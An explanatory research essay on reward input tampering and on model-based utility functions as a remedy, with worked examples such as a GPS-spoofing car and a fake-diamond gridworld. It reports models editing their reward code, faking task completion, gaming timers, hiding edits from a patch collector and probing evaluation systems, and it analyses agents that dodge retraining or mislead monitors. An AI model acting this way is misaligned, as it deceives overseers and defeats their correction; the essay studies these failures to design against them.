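# Model-based rewards as a solution to reward input tampering

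## How an agent gains by corrupting what its reward function sees

In reward input tampering, an artificial agent that acts to maximise a score changes the information reaching the program that computes it, so the score goes up although the task remains undone. Theorists have analysed the problem formally since at least 2011, mostly with mathematical models of agents far more capable than any that existed then. As a remedy, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed utility functions that compute the score from the agent's own learned model of the world.

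The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards it receives. At each time step, the world is in some state, meaning everything about it that matters for the task. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state includes where the dirt and furniture are. The agent takes an action, and the state changes. The agent rarely has access to the state itself and instead receives an observation, the partial information its sensors provide. A reward function, usually an ordinary computer program, turns information about the world into a number, and the agent chooses actions to maximize the sum of these numbers. The reward function also depends on sensors, so although the vacuum's designers care about the floor itself, the program computes the reward from a picture of the floor.

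*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines input tampering in terms of the relation between the task-relevant facts and what the reward function sees. Designers assume some such relation and tolerate a certain amount of variation in it. For example, a robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows of the room, which is acceptable. An agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relation beyond the range the designers intended. The definition refers to task-relevant facts rather than the whole state because a sensor can still show accurately what is in front of it after tampering. If a robot props a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, the camera shows the photograph accurately, but the image no longer depends on whether the floor is dirty. Inspecting the sensor alone can't settle whether tampering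 has happened, since the intended range depends on what the designers had in mind.

### Three ways to earn reward without doing the task

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward input tampering with a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The reward program runs as written, and arrival is the right thing to reward, but the program receives a false position.

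Reward function tampering changes the program that computes the reward, or the human feedback that trains it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experimental case. Anthropic trained a language model in a series of environments that offered opportunities for increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward. In 45 of 32,768 trials, the model edited that code to raise its reward. A model trained only to be helpful made no such attempt in 100,000 trials.

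An agent can also exploit a badly written reward function without tampering with the program or its inputs. In one boat-racing game, an agent earned points for passing checkpoints along the course, and it learned to circle them endlessly without finishing the race. The agent did pass every checkpoint it scored for, but the designers had rewarded the wrong behavior.

Everitt and colleagues count input tampering as a kind of gaming in which the agent feeds the reward function false information. The distinction still matters because the two problems need different fixes. A designer can fix the boat race by rewarding the agent for finishing, but restating the goal won't fix the GPS car, because its goal was already right. Anthropic draws the line differently. It reserves "reward tampering" for a model that alters its own training process, and it classifies an episode in which its model altered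 a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished as "specification gaming". By the 2021 definition, altering the checklist is a fair example of input tampering.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

Whether an agent has a reason to tamper depends on what its actions can affect and what affects its reward. Everitt and colleagues analyze this with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else, such as states and observations. A solid arrow from X to Y means X can affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

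An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Together, these conditions require a directed path on the diagram from a decision, through the event, to a reward, so without that path the agent has no such goal. The path doesn't prove that the goal exists, because an arrow means only that one quantity can depend on another, and the actual numbers may remove that dependence. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every situation, the agent gains nothing by tampering, even though all the arrows are present.

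If every path from a variable to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the variable can affect the reward only by changing what the agent knows when it acts. The agent's only motive to influence the variable is then to make it more informative. For example, an agent might read a thermometer before it sets a heater, with a reward that depends on the room's true temperature. Holding a match to the thermometer would gain the agent nothing, though wiping the glass might help. If the reward is instead computed from the thermometer reading, the reading affects the reward directly, and the agent can increase its reward by holding a match to the thermometer.

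### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask which idealised agents would use a "delusion box", an imagined device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. Part of each action is a small program, which the device runs on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. At the start, the device passes everything through unchanged. Their agents are modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world and takes the action with the highest expected value.

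The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It can program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. In Hibbard's restatement of the comparison, P is the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r, which is below 1, is the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone.

- Using the box is worth at least P. With probability P the box is there and delivers 1, and the bound counts nothing for the case where it is not.
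- Leaving the box alone is worth at most r·P + (1 − P). The agent gets r if the box exists. If the box does not exist, the bound generously allows it the full 1.

The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds r·P + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r). If honest work yields 0.5 on average, the agent switches by the time P reaches two thirds; if it yields 0.9, the agent switches by about 0.91. Doing the job better delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because r is below 1, which keeps the threshold below 1, and an agent that explores a world containing such a box can push its estimate of P as close to 1 as it likes.

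Hibbard notes that the argument is formal in style but falls short of a complete proof. It also makes two strong assumptions, that the box gives the agent total control over its input and that the agent has explored enough to know this. An actual agent may never find its box, or may find that using it has drawbacks. The argument does establish that a pure reward-maximiser has no internal motive to avoid using the box, so its choice depends on what it believes it can do.

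Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent that seeks a goal defined on its observations would also use the delusion box, as would one that seeks to predict its observations correctly. The one exception they find is a knowledge-seeking agent, which gains utility as its observations eliminate hypotheses about the world. Made-up data eliminate few hypotheses, so this agent will not use the box consistently. Hibbard considers this solution too narrow because people will want agents for purposes other than learning.

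### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a gridworld small enough to check by hand. The agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the most recent view of the goal area.

Two special tiles corrupt what the agent sees. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to the agent's view of one of the four visible tiles, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the agent's view as it moves, but trying to add a fifth clears them all. The layout contains only one real diamond, so without fakes the agent can see at most one. If it visits the fake-diamond tile four times and then walks to the goal area, it sees diamonds on every visible tile and receives the largest possible reward, even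 if the real diamond has not moved.

In the diagram for this world, the intended route to reward runs from action to state to observation to reward. The tampering route runs from action to observation function to observation to reward. The observation function is the rule that turns a state into what the sensor shows, and here it includes the pictures on the lens. Because both routes pass through the observation, a reward function that reads only the latest observation cannot reward one route more than the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude from the tampering route that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function's inputs. The diagram can show only that this goal is possible, but the reward count in the gridworld shows that the agent does have it in this world.

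The agent and the reward function share a sensor here, so the diagram contains paths from the observation through the agent's next action to later rewards. This weakens the motive to tamper, because an agent that covers its own lens can no longer see where it is going. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that camera without losing its own view, and the motive is stronger. Sharing a sensor protects only partly against tampering. The delusion-box agent overwrites only the part of its input that carries the reward and keeps the rest intact. In the gridworld, an agent that already knows the way to the goal area has little further need to see clearly.

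The more obvious defence is to isolate or encrypt the reward process so that the agent cannot reach it. Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. Any non-trivial task in the real world needs a complicated mechanism for judging whether it is done, and a sufficiently capable agent may find a way round most defences. They offer no proof of this forecast, but there is a good reason to take it seriously. Encryption protects the program and the wires, but an agent can still fool the camera by putting a photograph in front of it. They prefer to design agents that have no motive to tamper.

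### Falsified inputs in current systems

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. The closest real-world example they gave was a hypothesis that social media algorithms manipulate users' emotions to get more "likes". Their assessment is now out of date because language models can write and run code.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides the closest match to the gridworld. It tested language models on a text version of an older set of safety test worlds. In one, Tomato Watering, the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini collected an average observed reward of 13.26, but averaged only 3.41 on a hidden score that tracked the tomatoes actually watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with exploiting the observation channel, but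 it is weak evidence of a motive because the prompts left out the objective and the reward rule. In another test world, a model earned a high safety score because it mistook the tile that interrupts it for an object to pick up.

Developers and evaluators have also observed this behaviour in ordinary work. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that earlier versions of the model, when asked to find security flaws in software, occasionally inserted flaws and then presented them as pre-existing. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour of this sort in under 0.0002% of completions, and found no clear instance in the final version. The card also describes a simpler example of corrupted input, but gives no rate for it. On a test that rewarded faster training code, the model found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the computation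 there, so the timer measured only a lookup. The timer was the grader's only sensor for speed, and its reading no longer depended on how fast the computation ran, though one could also call the test badly written.

Reported rates of cheating in general are much higher, but they are not rates of input tampering. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model it checked attempted to cheat on its hacking tests at least some of the time. The common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the scope of the test, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. A model that steals the answer is not tampering with the grader's input, because the answer it submits is genuine. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers behaviour closer to input tampering. Over 97 tasks, the models Opus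 and Sonnet reached their answers without doing the work in roughly one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did so in half of its runs. In most of the runs judged this way, the agent reported a value that matched the reference but appeared in nothing it had run or read, so the match was no evidence that the agent had computed anything.

Isolation has worked well so far. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks from November, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an exploit attempt. In one of them, a model named Inkling edited the repository's patch collector to hide changes it had made outside the permitted paths. This was almost purely input tampering, and it gained the model nothing because the verifier used its own clean copy of the source and the checking code. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score in any trial. In a more serious case at AISI, a misconfigured test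 was impossible to solve, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. AISI judged that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

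## Defining the reward on a learned world model

Isolating the grader leaves the agent's motive to tamper in place. Hibbard proposed removing that motive by having the reward function read a learned world model, meaning a model that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. He took the idea from how he judged whether his own dogs were happy. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged them reasonably happy. He based that judgement on a mental picture of the house, built from what he had seen and heard. A film of happy dogs would not have changed it, because he knows that films are make-believe. An artificial agent could use its world model to judge its success in a similar way.

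### Hibbard's procedure

The agent first learns the model. Its history h lists every action it has taken and every observation it has received. A candidate model q is a program, usually stochastic, that takes in the actions and produces observations. The agent picks the candidate that maximizes P(h | q) · ρ(q).

The first factor is the probability that q would have produced the observations in h. If a candidate outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at every step, it gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The second factor is 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves a candidate's score, and the shorter of two programs that fit equally well scores higher. No known algorithm finds the best program in general, so a real agent would have to settle for a good one found by a limited search. While it learns,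 the agent follows a temporary utility function that makes it explore. It switches to its real task once its predictions are accurate enough, or at a time the designer has fixed.

The agent then matches the designer's specification to a variable in the model. The designer wrote the specification before the model existed, so it has to describe the variable in words, images or recordings. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find the part of its model that represents John Smith, and then the part that represents his health. This is easy in a model with a few labelled variables and much harder in a neural network.

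The last step is the scoring. The model has internal variables that the agent never observes directly, and several internal histories z may fit the same actions and observations. Hibbard averages over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

The agent multiplies each internal history's probability under the model by the utility that history would have if it had really happened, and adds up the results to get a score. If the task depends on one fact, with utility 1 when the fact is true and 0 when it is false, the score is the model's probability that the fact is true. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total of future scores, and uses the same model to predict what each action leads to.

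Because h includes the actions, the history records when the agent writes a false reading into its own sensor, and an accurate model treats that reading as uninformative. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments about the delusion box concern utility functions that depend only on observations, so his result does not contradict theirs.

### What the designer has to know beforehand

In a game such as chess, designers know the environment completely, so they can program the model in and write the utility function in terms of it. The physical world is too complex for that, but designers know a good deal about it and can put this partial knowledge into the specification. Hibbard concludes that designers who know nothing about the environment cannot define a model-based utility function, because they have nothing to describe.

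The specification is therefore an assumption about the world, and it may be wrong. It may match nothing in the learned model, or it may match several things. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later.

Hibbard argues that basing the reward on observations doesn't avoid the problem, because a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't choose a good function of observations either, and anyone who trusts a reward signal to tell the agent what to do already knows something important. This is right, but a designer who uses a reward signal needs to know only that it tracks the task, while one who defines the reward on a learned model must describe the task in terms that will fit a model nobody has seen yet. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, say the main drawback of Hibbard's approach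 is that someone has to specify the utility function by hand, which is difficult for a goal as vague as making humans happy.

### Predicting a hidden bit

Hibbard gives two examples, and the second is easier to follow. The environment contains a hidden bit, which it redraws at random every fourth step and otherwise leaves unchanged. The agent's sensor shows the bit unless the agent overwrites the reading with a value of its own, which makes the sensor a one-bit delusion box. The agent also makes a guess at each step and scores 1 if the guess matches the hidden bit at the next step.

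The specification refers to the environment variable that the sensor observes, so it must be linked to the hidden bit rather than the reading. The agent can discover by experiment that the two differ. If it overwrites the reading for a step or two between redraws and then stops, the reading returns to its earlier value. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so an accurate model needs a separate variable for it.

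An agent that watches the sensor predicts the bit correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the remaining one, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that always overwrites the reading learns nothing about the bit and averages 0.5, so leaving the sensor alone is better. If the score depended on the reading instead, the agent could overwrite each reading to match its last guess and score 1 every time.

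The agent watches only because information helps it guess. In this example, it needs just one true reading, right after each redraw, so it could fake the other three and still average 0.875. In Hibbard's first example, however, the hidden pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at every step, so even one faked reading slightly reduces the agent's accuracy.

Hibbard himself points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it no longer places a higher value on true observations. Hibbard (2015) answers in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is fundamentally stochastic. That doesn't fully settle the matter, because the agent needs to keep looking only if it remains uncertain about the facts its task depends on, and in some tasks it may not. Losing its reason to look doesn't give the agent a reason to tamper, since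 a faked reading wouldn't change its score. The danger is that an indifferent agent, while doing something else, might disable a sensor that people rely on.

Hibbard shows all this only by example and offers no proof for a broad class of agents. Both of his environments are also unusually simple because the agent's actions affect only its view of the hidden variables, not the variables themselves.

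### The car with the faulty GPS

In the example of the self-driving car with the GPS bug, actions do affect the outcome. Suppose the car earns 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. If it drives, it arrives with probability 0.9. If it exploits the bug, it stays where it is, but the GPS receiver reports with probability 1 that it is at the destination.

With a reward based on the GPS reading, driving is worth 0.9 and spoofing is worth 1, so the car spoofs. With a model-based reward, driving is still worth 0.9, but spoofing is worth p, the probability the model assigns to the car having arrived when it has spoofed its receiver and stayed put. The car prefers spoofing only if p exceeds 0.9. An accurate model puts p close to 0, because the history shows that the car exploited the bug and never drove. The car therefore chooses to drive, even though it can still spoof.

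The car's motive now depends on p, a number inside its model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer for gross errors but a weaker one for p, which concerns a situation the car may never have been in. A model could be excellent on ordinary roads and still get p wrong.

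### Averaging over states or scoring the belief

Everitt and colleagues describe model-based rewards in two forms. In the 2019 version of their paper, the agent infers the current state from its history, then imagines, state by state, what would happen under each policy (a rule for choosing actions). The reward function scores each imagined state, in which the car either has or hasn't arrived. The agent accounts for uncertainty only by averaging over many imagined futures. Hibbard's formula also averages over possible states.

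In the 2021 version, the agent predicts its own future belief states, and the reward function scores them directly. A belief state is the model's summary of the history. It may be a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world, or the internal state of a neural network.

When the belief state is a list of probabilities, a reward on states is a special case of a reward on beliefs. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) explains that a reward on states is linear in the belief, because it is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by that state's probability. A general belief-dependent reward can be any function of the probabilities, and engineers use this freedom deliberately. They can reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty, as in sensor control, or for increasing it, as in systems that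 protect privacy. A designer who only wants the task done could accidentally reward the agent for either.

The following example, which is not from any of these papers, shows how this can happen. After the car has driven, its model gives a probability of 0.9 that it has arrived. The car can now leave a perfect position sensor on or switch it off. The designer regards 85% certainty as good enough, so the reward is 1 whenever the model's probability of arrival is at least 0.85.

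- With the sensor off, the belief stays at 0.9 and the car gets 1 for certain.
- With the sensor on, the belief rises to 1 with probability 0.9 and falls to 0 with probability 0.1. The car gets 0.9 on average.

The car gains by turning off its sensor, even though its model is accurate and 0.9 is the right belief for a car that has driven but not looked. Under a linear reward, this gain disappears, because the car expects 0.9 with the sensor off and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 with it on. The two are equal for any sensor if the belief is calibrated, meaning that events the model gives a probability of 0.9 happen nine times in ten, because new evidence then leaves the belief unchanged on average. Looking becomes worthwhile once the car can act on what it sees, which is also why Hibbard's agent keeps watching its sensor. If a car that finds itself in the wrong place can try again with the same odds,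 looking raises its expected reward to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

A stricter threshold of 0.95 reverses the incentive, because the car then earns nothing with the sensor off and 0.9 with it on. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function can withhold reward in this way until it is clear that the task is complete, which encourages the agent to produce evidence of completion.

They add that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise, the agent may "game" the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The threshold of 0.85 breaks this condition because it counts a belief of 0.9 as arrival, although one in ten cars with that belief is somewhere else. A linear reward doesn't require a decision about whether the car has arrived, but it does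 need probabilities for definite states of the world, which a neural network's internal state may not provide in a form that a designer can use.

### Rewarding the whole history

Everitt and colleagues also consider an alternative reward function that takes the full record of actions and observations as input and doesn't use a model. They show that if a deterministic policy (one that involves no chance) reliably performs the task, some reward function of this kind avoids input tampering. The record contains every action, so the function can check whether the agent has followed that policy and withhold reward once the agent deviates. In their gridworld, the function would reward the agent only for taking one step up, moving to the right and then stopping. A detour to the tile that adds fake diamonds would earn nothing.

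The proof also shows why the design is mostly impractical. A designer who can write down the right policy can simply program the agent to follow it. A useful reward function lets the designer specify success without specifying how to achieve it. This is hard to do from raw records when the agent can change what its observations mean. For the car, the function might compare the GPS trace with the wheel speed and reject any sudden jump across town. Enough rules like this would amount to a hand-built model of the car and its surroundings.

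The two designs are similar, because Hibbard's u(h) is also a function of the history. It uses the learned model to interpret the history, so the designer doesn't have to write out the interpretation. Everitt and colleagues add that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can. The belief state is shorter, and it holds the information the agent plans with. Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine which kind of reward is easier to design or train.

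### Why a model that predicts the observed reward is not enough

Many reinforcement-learning agents already have a world model, which they ordinarily use to predict the reward they will receive. Everitt and Hutter formally compare two agents that share a model B, which gives the probability of reaching state s after action a.

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r, where r is the reward it expects to observe in state s.
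- The utility agent, which is their version of Hibbard's proposal, maximises Σ B(s | a) · u(s).

Suppose a chess program can rig its sensor to report a win. The reinforcement-learning agent's model correctly predicts that rigging the sensor will produce the maximum observed reward, so the agent rigs it. The utility agent predicts the same state, but u scores the position on the board, which rigging the sensor does not improve. The same distinction applies to the GPS car. If its model predicts the observed reward, it assigns spoofing a reward of 1, and making the model more accurate only strengthens that prediction.

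A system can compute its reward from the model's internal state and still have a motive to tamper, because the motive depends on what the designers trained that computation to match. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), is a clear example. It learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. A small network attached to its world model, the reward head, learned to predict the rewards recorded in the data. The agent then practised in games simulated by the world model to maximise the reward head's output. This is a reinforcement-learning agent by Everitt and Hutter's definitions.

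Dreamer 4 has little opportunity to act on the motive to tamper, because Hafner and colleagues derived the rewards from events logged in the recordings and the agent learned without playing the actual game. But if someone applied the same method to data from a car that had found the GPS bug, the reward head would learn to predict a reward of 1 for spoofing.

The navigation agent in *Perception into Imagination* (November 2026) has more of the parts that Hibbard's method needs. It keeps an explicit record of its own position and its targets' positions, and passes this record to its reward head. A designer could define success directly in terms of those positions. Training instead fits the head to the reward that follows each action, so the head would also learn from any false reward in the data.

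In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) come closer to Hibbard's proposal. Their robot practises inside a world model, and a classifier reads the model's internal state and gives a reward of 1 if the task looks complete and 0 if it does not. They trained the classifiers on demonstrations of each task, with the states after completion as the positive examples, so the reward is based on people's examples of a finished task rather than on a signal the robot received. On eight simulated tasks, this practice raised average success from 63.7% to 74.8%. The yes-or-no output discards the classifier's confidence, as the 0.85 threshold does in the car example. However, no new camera images arrive during imagined practice, so the robot has no camera view to interfere with while it learns.

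Tharwat and colleagues warn that a robot trained this way can exploit its model's prediction errors, so they add a penalty for straying far from the original policy's actions. They drop the penalty when the robot learns in the environment itself, because they argue that a real reward leaves nothing to exploit. This is reasonable for their benchmark, where the simulator reports success, but it would not hold for a car that takes its reward from a GPS receiver.

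## Choosing which version of the model scores the future

If the reward is based on the agent's beliefs, an agent that can't gain by faking its observations might still gain by corrupting those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues discussed this objection in the 2019 version of their paper and compared it to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that makes its user believe the world is perfect.

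### Belief tampering

Their answer is that an agent chooses a plan using its current beliefs about the future. Anything it does now can corrupt only the beliefs of its later self, which play no part in the present choice. As an example, they imagine adding a belief-changing device to the world of rocks and diamonds. The agent compares collecting diamonds with using the device. If its model is accurate, it predicts that collecting will put more diamonds in the goal area, so it collects, regardless of how many diamonds its later self would believe were there after using the device.

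"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" (2019) therefore concluded that agents with model-based rewards have no incentive to tamper with their beliefs or with the inputs to their reward function. The paper's diagram only partly supports this conclusion. A full depiction of the agent's beliefs would have to include the diagram itself, so the diagram shows the agent's memory instead. Every path from that memory to a later reward runs through the agent's own actions, so the agent's only incentive regarding its memory is to keep it informative. According to the paper, this covers many kinds of belief tampering but not all.

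A footnote in the same version explains how a designer could bring the motive back. The agent would predict its own future "mental states" instead of future states of the world, and its reward would depend on the beliefs in those mental states. The 2021 version's reward function also scores predicted belief states, but this doesn't bring the motive back, because the agent predicts them with its present model. It feeds that model the actions and observations that a plan would lead to, and scores what the model would conclude, not what the later agent will actually believe.

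For example, suppose the self-driving car can drive to its destination, spoof its GPS receiver, or rewrite its own model so that the new model assigns probability 1 to the car having arrived. The table gives the expected reward of each plan under three ways of scoring it.

| Plan | GPS reading | Later model's belief | Present model's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Spoof the GPS and stay put | 1 | near 0 | near 0 |
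| Rewrite the model and stay put | 0 | 1 | near 0 |

The car will spoof the reading if it is scored on the reading, and rewrite its model if it is scored on what it later believes. It will drive only if its present model scores the plan. Wiping its memory wouldn't raise that score either, because the present model uses the record of actions that the plan would produce, whether or not the later car remembers them.

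### The 2021 objective

In the algorithm from the 2021 version, the agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = E[ Σ R(B_i; θ_t) | b_t, M_t, π ]

where the sum runs over every future step i, from t + 1 to the last step of the episode. The present step is t, b_t is the agent's present belief state, and M_t is its present model. B_i is the belief state that M_t would reach at step i if the agent followed π. R turns a belief state into a number, and θ_t stands for the reward function's settings as they are now. E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by the probabilities in M_t.

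The safety argument depends on the subscripts. As the agent looks ahead, i increases but t stays fixed. If the formula used θ_i, the settings in force at step i, the agent could raise its score by changing those settings before step i. If it used M_i, the agent could do the same by changing the model.

### When the model changes

The agent's model may change over time, because the agent has tampered with it or because its training has continued. Everitt and colleagues show with a small example why this causes trouble. One model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while its successor represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9).

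Suppose the reward function returns the first number. The agent gets the most reward by bringing about state 1 under the old model but state 2 under the new one, even though neither the world nor the reward function has changed. The agent may then undo its own earlier work, which Everitt and colleagues call time-inconsistency.

A reordered list is easy to repair, because each entry in the new model still has a counterpart in the old one. But a new model may contain nothing that the goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an agent that has learned classical physics must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, it can no longer use its goal to judge which states are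 good.

De Blanc proposed translating the goal from the old model to the new one. His method uses a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second map in the other direction. A search adjusts both maps so that each model, when translated through them, predicts the other's behaviour and sensor readings as closely as possible. The agent then values a new state by the average utility of the old states it maps to.

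He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs matches each new end to the corresponding old end and splits the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner positions. The translated goal gives utility 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, which is the desired result.

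This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right-hand end directly. If the goal had been the third position of four, the same map would give full utility to the fourth position of five and about half to the middle one, and it is less clear that a designer would want that. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it applies to only one class of models and becomes intractable for large ones.

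De Blanc also considers avoiding the crisis by defining the agent's goal only in terms of its sensor readings. The agent could then replace its model without losing the goal, since the readings remain the same kind of thing. He rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for what designers want, and the agent may seek to manipulate it. Defining the goal on the model instead removes this incentive to tamper, but the goal may not survive a change of model.

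### Planning for the change or ignoring it

The formula for V(π) does not specify what the agent assumes about how it will choose its later actions. A TI-considering agent (TI is short for time-inconsistency) predicts that it will choose them with whatever model it has by then. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose them all with its current model.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) stated an early form of this distinction in causal notation. One kind of agent evaluates do(π_t = π), meaning that it adopts policy π now and allows for later changes to the policy. The other evaluates do(π_t:∞ = π), in which the policy never changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) had called the corresponding agents "realistic" and "ignorant". It contrasted both with a "hedonistic" agent,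 which evaluates the future using its future utility function and so resembles the car that rewrites its model.

The car's reward function increases with the first number in its belief state, which is the probability that it has arrived. Engineers plan to retrain the model halfway through the trip, and the new model will list that probability second, so the retrained car will avoid its destination. The car can prevent the retraining by taking a detour that lowers its expected reward from 0.9 to 0.8.

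- The TI-considering car predicts that its retrained self will stop short. By its present scoring, allowing the retraining is worth about 0 and the detour is worth 0.8, so it takes the detour.
- The TI-ignoring car assumes that it will keep driving as planned in either case. Allowing the retraining looks worth 0.9 and the detour 0.8, so it lets the engineers proceed.

Everitt and colleagues state both results in general form. A TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its model. It can also protect its objective by making sure someone updates the reward function to match the new model, which would be harmless and even helpful. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future model, provided the designers also make it assume that its later selves won't treat their new models as evidence about the world.

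The TI-ignoring car is easier to correct, but it plans for a future that won't happen, and after the retraining it stops short of its destination. If a disk fault rather than an engineer were about to scramble the model, the numbers would be the same, so the TI-considering car would take the detour and save its model, and the TI-ignoring car would not. Everitt and colleagues, discussing changes to the reward function, say the choice depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting people make changes. The same applies to changes to the model. The TI-ignoring agent looks like the better choice for a system whose designers expect to find mistakes in it, since people can guard against disk faults by other means.

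Designers may also end up with one kind of agent without choosing it. Q-learning, a standard training method, rates an action by the best action that could follow it. A related method, SARSA, uses the action that actually followed. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents, while some variants of SARSA may produce TI-considering ones.

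### When others can read the model

Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues give an example of a reward function that isn't private, in which an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

Something similar can happen with a model. Suppose the car park at the destination has a gate that opens when the car's model indicates that the car is nearby. The car's current model correctly predicts that editing this indication will open the gate and get the car inside sooner. Even a TI-ignoring car then has a reason to edit its model, because the edit changes the world directly. A safety monitor that reads an agent's beliefs and acts on them violates the assumption in the same way, so a developer who adds one can't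 rely on the argument without checking what the agent would gain by misleading the monitor.

### Adding the current reward function

The other assumption, that the reward function is fixed, can be relaxed by treating the reward function the same way as the model. The agent judges every imagined future by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite all of their own code.

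Another version of the gridworld illustrates this. Two tiles hold the settings that decide whether rocks and diamonds earn or lose points, and stepping on a tile flips its setting. At the start, the settings wrongly reward rocks. A user standing elsewhere in the grid corrects the settings if the agent passes by.

- A standard reinforcement-learning agent flips the settings so that both objects earn points, then collects both.
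- A TI-considering agent that scores with its current reward function avoids both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks.
- A TI-ignoring agent with the same scoring neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

An appendix to the 2021 version combines the two methods, as the objective V(π) already does by fixing both θ and M at the present step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, reward tampering is not an instrumental goal for an agent with such an objective that also ignores future changes to θ and M. One assumption is that the reward function reads the belief states correctly. The 2019 claim about input tampering did not include this condition, although the surrounding discussion did.

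Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the sensor could in principle be fixed in the same way, by scoring each imagined future as the present, untampered camera would show it. But the agent would need a description of how every state of the world appears to the camera, and designers rarely have one. The reward function, by contrast, is usually a program on a nearby computer that the agent can run.

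### Whether trained policies fit the argument

The argument so far concerns agents that choose actions by scoring imagined futures with a formula their designers wrote. Everitt and colleagues make claims only about the objective that designers set for training, not about what the trained network comes to pursue. They also assume that the agent learns while it acts, which leaves out training on a fixed set of past data. A language model trained by reinforcement learning usually has no separate planner that computes V(π), so whether the argument applies depends on what training has produced inside the model.

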